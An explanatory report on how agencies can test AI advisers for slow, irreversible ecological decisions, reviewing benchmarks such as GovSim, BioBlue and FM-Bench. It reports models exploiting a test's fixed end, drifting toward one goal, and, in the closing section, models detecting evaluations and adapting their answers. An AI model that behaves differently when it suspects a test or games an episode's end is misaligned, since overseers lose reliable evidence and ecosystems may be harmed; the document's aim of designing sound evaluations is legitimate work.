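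Governments are far from agreeing on who would control a solar geoengineering system. According to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), states and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage, while rules lag behind. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't settle what happens when major powers want different temperatures.

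ARIA, a British government research agency with a £56.8 million programme on climate cooling, said in *Who decides?* (2026) in November that there was still no agreement on who would decide on deployment or control it. In two studies ARIA funded, politics and strategic competition tended to drive the negotiations, and scientific experts were often overlooked. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that led both studies, has also published *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), which gives policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 for testing possible rules.

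Existing rules are patchy. In 2010, countries in the UN biodiversity convention made a non-binding agreement to hold off on geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, except for small studies. Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments in 2023, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed laws against the practice. Outdoor research has also met strong resistance. Harvard researchers gave up their plan for a small balloon experiment in 2024. But interest continues. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a November meeting of researchers, advocates and funders.

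Field trials can answer only some of the open questions. A small one can show how particles spread and how much light they reflect, but Waxman and colleagues accept that it can't show the effect on the climate. Petchetti and Visioni's result suggests that distinguishing the regional effects of two strategies would take about a decade of injection strong enough to cool the planet by half a degree. By then, the trial would be a deployment that nobody could safely stop suddenly. This is a strong reason not to start soon, but a much weaker reason to stop work on models and measurement, which would also help governments detect an injection that somebody else had started.

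## Testing an AI adviser before the real outcomes are known

An agency choosing an AI adviser for species releases can't wait decades to find out whether the advice was good. It can test the adviser on simulated systems, past decisions and pairs of cases with opposite answers, and check whether the adviser finds the relevant studies. Simulations come first because if the adviser's recommendations repeatedly destroy simulated fish stocks, the agency can reject it without running the other tests.

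The agency should set the pass marks before it sees any results. Ammar and colleagues recommend choosing them with the people who will use the system, based on how much risk is acceptable for each decision. If the agency waits until afterwards, it may be tempted to set them just below the score of the system it already wants to buy.

### Simulated systems the adviser hasn't seen

Management strategy evaluation means testing a complete management rule, including its surveys and errors, in many simulated versions of the system. One model stands in for the real sea, and the adviser never sees its equations or the true stock. Each simulated year has four steps:

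1. The model produces a survey, with realistic errors and delays.
2. The adviser receives the survey and past records, and recommends a catch limit.
3. The simulated agency applies the limit, perhaps a year late or with some illegal fishing on top.
4. The model calculates the true stock for the next year.

The testers then score what happened to the true stock and the catch.

The fishery from the first section starts with a stock of 100,000 tonnes and can't recover if it falls below 40,000. Suppose 100,000 tonnes is also the most the sea can hold. One adviser sets the catch at 15% of the surveyed stock, and another sets it at 10%.

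| Simulated fishery | 15% rule | 10% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces 15,000 tonnes a year, accurate surveys | Stock stays at 100,000, catch is 15,000 | Stock stays at 100,000, catch is 10,000 |
| Replaces 5,000 tonnes a year, accurate surveys | Stock falls below 40,000 in year 15 | Stock levels off at about 50,000 |
| Replaces 5,000 tonnes a year, surveys 30% too high | Stock falls below 40,000 in year 8 | Stock falls below 40,000 in year 27 |

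A tester who used only the first fishery would choose the 15% rule. The 10% rule works for a poor stock if surveys are accurate, but fails if the stock is poor and surveys overestimate it. A 20-year test would miss this failure because the stock would still be at about 42,000 tonnes.

Some of the simulators should be new to the adviser's developers, ideally built by a different team with different equations. Some should contradict the adviser's assumptions. For example, testers could give it the misleading model from Boettiger's forecast trap and see whether it detects the problem. Others could add a new disease or a slow fall in productivity.

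Testing for rare disasters takes many simulated runs. To be 95% confident that the chance of collapse is below 5%, testers need 59 runs without a collapse, and for a chance below 1% they need 299. That confidence applies only to the simulators they used.

An adviser's score should also be compared with the scores of simple programs. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had AI models run a football club for 20 simulated years and scored four simple programs on the same scale. A program that acted at random scored −17, one that did nothing scored −1, a hand-written rule scored 17, and one that could see the hidden state of the game scored 96. A fishery test could use the same four comparisons. If the adviser can't beat a simple written rule, the agency should use the rule, because people can check it.

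### Replaying old decisions

In a historical replay, evaluators give the adviser the file as it stood on the day of a real decision and ask for a recommendation. For example, the file on the Christmas Island pipistrelle might end in 2006, when researchers were urging its capture. Real files contain contradictory reports and advice from experts with a stake in the decision, which simulators usually leave out.

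A language model has probably been trained on accounts of how past interventions turned out. If testers ask it whether to release cane toads in Queensland in 1935, an answer of "no" is therefore little evidence of good judgement. Ammar and colleagues warn that benchmark scores may reflect memorisation when developers don't disclose what a model was trained on. They recommend using test data from after the model's training and favouring models with documented training data.

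Recent data are less useful for slow interventions. If a release is too recent for its result to be in the model's training data, the testers usually don't know the result either. Old files that an agency never published are better.

Testers have to disguise well-known cases by changing the names, dates and places and rescaling the numbers. A toad that hunts beetles in sugar cane is easy to recognise, so testers could replace it with a lizard that hunts weevils in vineyards and keep the same gaps in the evidence. They can check the disguise by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which real case the disguised one resembles.

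Evaluators can also reverse the decisive facts in a case file about releasing a predator to control a pest. In the second version, fenced trials have shown that the predator controls the pest, and feeding tests have shown that it is harmless to native animals. An adviser that objects just as strongly to this version may be relying on memory rather than the file, or may object to every release.

The testers' hindsight can also distort the replay. People who know the outcome tend to pick documents that point towards it, so the file should contain everything the decision makers had. A panel that doesn't know the outcome should then judge which recommendations were reasonable. Catching some pipistrelles in 2006 would have been reasonable even if they had later died in captivity.

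Replaying past decisions can't measure an adviser's performance precisely, because there are few good cases. An adviser that gets 16 out of 20 right scores 80%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the cases are all famous disasters caused by action, an adviser that opposes every intervention will score perfectly. The test set also needs successful interventions, such as the release of the moth that controlled Australia's prickly pear, and rescues that started too late.

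### Pairs of cases with opposite answers

Testers can write cases in pairs to catch an adviser that always recommends waiting. The cases in each pair differ in only one or two facts, but acting is right in one and waiting is right in the other. For the European green crab, both cases could have the same estuary and trapping costs, but one would have few incoming larvae and the other too many for trapping to help.

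Testers should count wrong recommendations to intervene (false actions) separately from wrong recommendations to hold back (false waits). The table shows four invented advisers tested on 100 pairs, and the losses their errors would cause in two settings. In the bird release discussed earlier, a false action causes a loss of 120 and a false wait causes a loss of 100. The second setting is a rescue in which catching animals unnecessarily does little harm, so the example assumes a loss of 10 for a false action and 100 for a false wait.

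| Adviser | False actions | False waits | Cases right | Total cost, bird releases | Total cost, rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0 | 100 | 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cautious | 10 | 30 | 80% | 4,200 | 3,100 |
| Bold | 30 | 10 | 80% | 4,600 | 1,300 |
| Always acts | 100 | 0 | 50% | 12,000 | 1,000 |

The cautious and bold advisers are right equally often, but the bold one is much better at rescues. Always acting works even better for rescues because an unnecessary one costs so little, but an agency doesn't need AI to follow that rule. Counting the pairs in which both answers are right shows whether an adviser can tell when to act and when to wait. Always acting and always waiting both score zero, while the cautious and bold advisers each get between 60 and 70 pairs right.

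Real proposals won't be split evenly between good and bad. Suppose only 10 out of 100 proposed releases are worthwhile. The cautious adviser would recommend 7 of those 10, along with 9 of the 90 bad ones, so more than half of its recommendations to act would be wrong. Ammar and colleagues therefore prefer precision and recall to plain accuracy. Precision is the share of those recommendations that are right, here 44%. Recall is the share of the worthwhile releases that the adviser recommends, here 70%.

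In many cases, a third possible answer is to run a trial. Testers need to check when the trial would produce a result, as well as its design. If the result would arrive after the last animals had probably died, recommending the trial counts as a false wait.

An adviser also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych studied this for software tools, and an ecological version could use pairs of similar actions that differ in reversibility, such as releasing sterile or fertile male insects. The sterile males die without leaving offspring, while fertile ones may establish a permanent population. An adviser that only looks for the word "release" would treat both the same way.

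### Checking the evidence

An adviser may reason well but miss an important study. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on Conservation Evidence, a database of studies of conservation actions. They used 45 multiple-choice questions to compare the models with six of the experts who maintain the database.

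The best search method combined keyword search with search by meaning, then used a small model to rank the results. It found the right document for 88.9% of the questions, compared with an average of 87.8% for the experts. With this method, GPT-4o answered 97.8% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 94.8% for the experts. One question is worth 2.2 percentage points, so these differences mean little. The experts typically took over two minutes per question.

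A larger set of 1,867 questions shows how much the search contributed.

| What GPT-4o had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own memory | 69.8% |
| Documents found by the best search method | 90.2% |
| The right document, supplied by the researchers | 95.3% |

An agency should therefore make its adviser search a trusted database, and should test the search separately from the answers. It should also test the adviser on the subjects the agency works on. The models did relatively badly on reptiles and on controlling invasive freshwater species, which often involves irreversible decisions.

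These models date from 2024, and multiple-choice questions are easier than writing advice. Random guessing would get a quarter of them right. The database lists 3,890 actions but has studies for only 2,250, and the test left out the other 42%. For those, the right answer is that no study in the database has tested the action. A model that has learned to always choose an answer may invent one instead, so testers should include questions about unstudied actions.

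Testers should check whether the adviser reports how long each study lasted. A study that followed released animals for two years can't show whether the population survived for twenty.

### What language models have done in similar tests

#### Sharing a fishery

GovSim is the best-known test of how language models manage a natural resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately and then discuss the results. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. When the lake is full, the agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely.

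The best model of the time, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. That figure also covers two other versions of the game with the same equations, one about grazing and one about pollution. Many of the other models caused the resource to collapse in the first month or two.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery test with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as before. Some weaker models passed after the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. But that amount was the sustainable limit, so the prompt also gave them the result of the key calculation.

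The replication also replaced the fishery with a mathematically equivalent problem in which housemates had to clear rubbish. Of eight models that had failed the fishery test, five survived every run of the new version. One wording is not enough to show how well a model manages a resource, so testers should present each case in several ways.

In a September 2026 version, the agents can write rules as short computer programs, vote on them and are then subject to the results. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran eight models five times each in several conditions. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, so the group needed 35.

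| Condition | Groups that finished with nobody starving, no rules | The same, with self-made rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful: the lake can yield 50 a round | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declining: the yield falls to 32.5 a round | 5% | 5% |

In the plentiful lake, nine more runs out of 40 succeeded. This improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it may be partly luck.

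The declining lake is the better model of a fishery in a warming sea. The group had just enough to survive there, but only if it saved the early surplus for the later shortage. An adviser that does well in a stable simulator may fail when conditions decline, so conditions should slowly worsen in at least one of the simulators.

Rehm also asked the models to vote on a law that would expel a member of the group. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview showed the named victim leaving at once, and 55% when the removal would come in a later round. Showing voters the full code didn't eliminate the difference. The delayed version also left out the victim's name, so delay alone may not explain the result. An adviser on slow interventions mostly has to weigh harms that are delayed and have no named victim, so testers could describe the same loss once as immediate and specific and once as distant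 and general, then check whether the advice changes more than the agency's discount factor justifies.

#### Measuring how short-sighted an adviser is

In a related test, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model a shared energy reserve that refilled fastest when about half full. Each copy was supposed to maintain its own electricity supply, and the copies couldn't communicate. They preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drained it below the level at which it refilled fastest within five to seven rounds, which reduced their own later supply.

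The researchers then calculated what optimisers with different discount factors would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, even selfish optimisers preserved the reserve. The models behaved more like optimisers with a lower one.

An agency can test an adviser by comparing the adviser's catch limits with those the best policy would set at several discount factors. If officials approved a factor of 0.99 but the adviser's limits most closely match the best policy at 0.90, the adviser is giving future losses far less weight than officials intended.

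These shared-resource games test cooperation as well as foresight. Advising a single agency that controls the whole catch is easier because the agency has no rivals. But the people in Moxnes's reindeer experiments had no rivals either, and they still overgrazed the lichen.

#### Drifting towards one goal

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, working alone on 100-step tasks. They ran each task ten times. Both models could usually keep one quantity near a target. When they had two quantities to manage, they often started well and then kept increasing one while neglecting the other, even though the feedback penalised too much as well as too little.

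In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities close to their targets until about step 40, then kept adding to one of them until it was more than 220 units too high, although random changes were only a few units per step. Once a model had started to drift, it usually didn't recover. In a different task, the models had to balance two kinds of harvest. Explicitly reminding them to do so helped but didn't prevent every failure.

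One model also overharvested a renewable resource, while the other let it fill up and then took less than it could have. Averaging the two would have hidden both errors.

Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may not drift in this way, but checking takes little effort. A test of 40 decisions would cover 40 years of annual catch limits, but less than seven hours of operation for a controller that adjusts floodgates every ten minutes. Tests should therefore include more decisions than the adviser will make between human reviews.

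#### Managing towards a fixed end

Newer models can manage for much longer. All 15 models tested on FM-Bench, a football management game, completed the 20 simulated years, with 340 to 400 decision points. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 91, close to the 96 scored by a program that could see the game's hidden state. Four of the six first-time human players lost their jobs before the end. The game uses no real names or data, so knowing real football results doesn't help.

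Higher-scoring models tended to cut slow-paying investments, such as youth academies, as the end approached (the rank correlation was −0.58). Claude Fable 5 reduced them from 2.4 a season to 0.8 in the last four years. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building facilities in year 19.

A 20-year test of fishing advice that counts only the catch rewards taking every remaining fish in the final year, even though the stock has to last beyond the test. A training episode that stops too early creates the same problem. A more capable adviser is more likely to discover this strategy, so the test could give its highest score to the adviser that destroys the stock.

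Ending the test at random only partly solves the problem, because a 5% chance of ending each year has the same effect on the adviser's incentives as a discount factor of 0.95, which gives little weight to distant losses. A better method is to run the simulator for another century under a fixed rule after the adviser's last decision and count those years in the score. Testers can also compare the advice for year 15 when the adviser is told the test will end in year 20 with the advice when it is told the test will run for another hundred years. If the advice is less careful when the end is near, the adviser is optimising for the end of the test.

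Other results from FM-Bench are also useful for designing tests:

- **Short tests can pick the wrong winner.** In one of the simulated worlds, the ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking. The model that led after both five and ten years finished twelfth.
- **A written plan isn't evidence of good management.** Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should invest its idle cash, but finished one run with about 2.1 billion unspent. Testers should score what an adviser recommends at each step as well as the strategy it describes.
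- **Feedback doesn't guarantee learning.** After hundreds of rejected bids for players, the models still hadn't learned what prices sellers would accept. The typical model needed 30 offers for each signing, while the program with hidden information needed one.

Wang and colleagues designed FM-Bench so that a club in trouble can recover, and a manager who loses the job can restart with a lower score. It therefore tests slow results but not permanent loss. In GovSim, the fish stock can collapse permanently, but it responds within a month and the agents know how fast the fish multiply. None of these tests combines long delays, disputed models and irreversible harm, so even a high score on all of them would not show whether an AI can give good advice when all three are present.

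### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that the adviser will behave the same way in use as it does in testing. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect. The training experiments by Højmark and colleagues point to the same risk.

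Monitoring the adviser after deployment helps but may not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Disguising a case to stop the AI adviser from using a memorised answer can make it more obvious that the case is a test. For example, a file about "Species A" on "Island B", with round numbers and no irrelevant letters, looks like a test. Disguised cases therefore need plausible names, untidy data and the irrelevant documents that an agency's files usually contain. If the adviser can search a database or run a model, those tools must also return realistic results that agree with the file.

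To estimate how much recognising a test changes the adviser's behaviour, testers can give it the same cases twice, once labelled as an evaluation and once as a routine request. If the rate of false actions is 10% with the evaluation label and 25% with the routine one, the agency should plan for at least 25%. If the two rates are the same, the result is less informative, because the adviser may have treated both versions as tests.

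The most realistic test uses decisions that the agency is making anyway. The adviser receives each file as it arrives, and the software stores the adviser's recommendation where the officials can't see it. The officials make their own decision, and the agency later compares it with the recommendation. The adviser has few clues that this is a test, because the files and the questions are real.

An agency that sets yearly catch limits for 30 lakes would collect 30 recommendations from an AI adviser in the first year. It could compare the adviser's forecasts with the next survey and have independent experts review every case where the adviser and officials disagreed. It still wouldn't know what would have happened if it had followed the advice it rejected. An agency that releases one species every ten years would learn very little this way, so it would have to rely more on simulations, replays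 and paired cases, and should give the adviser less authority.
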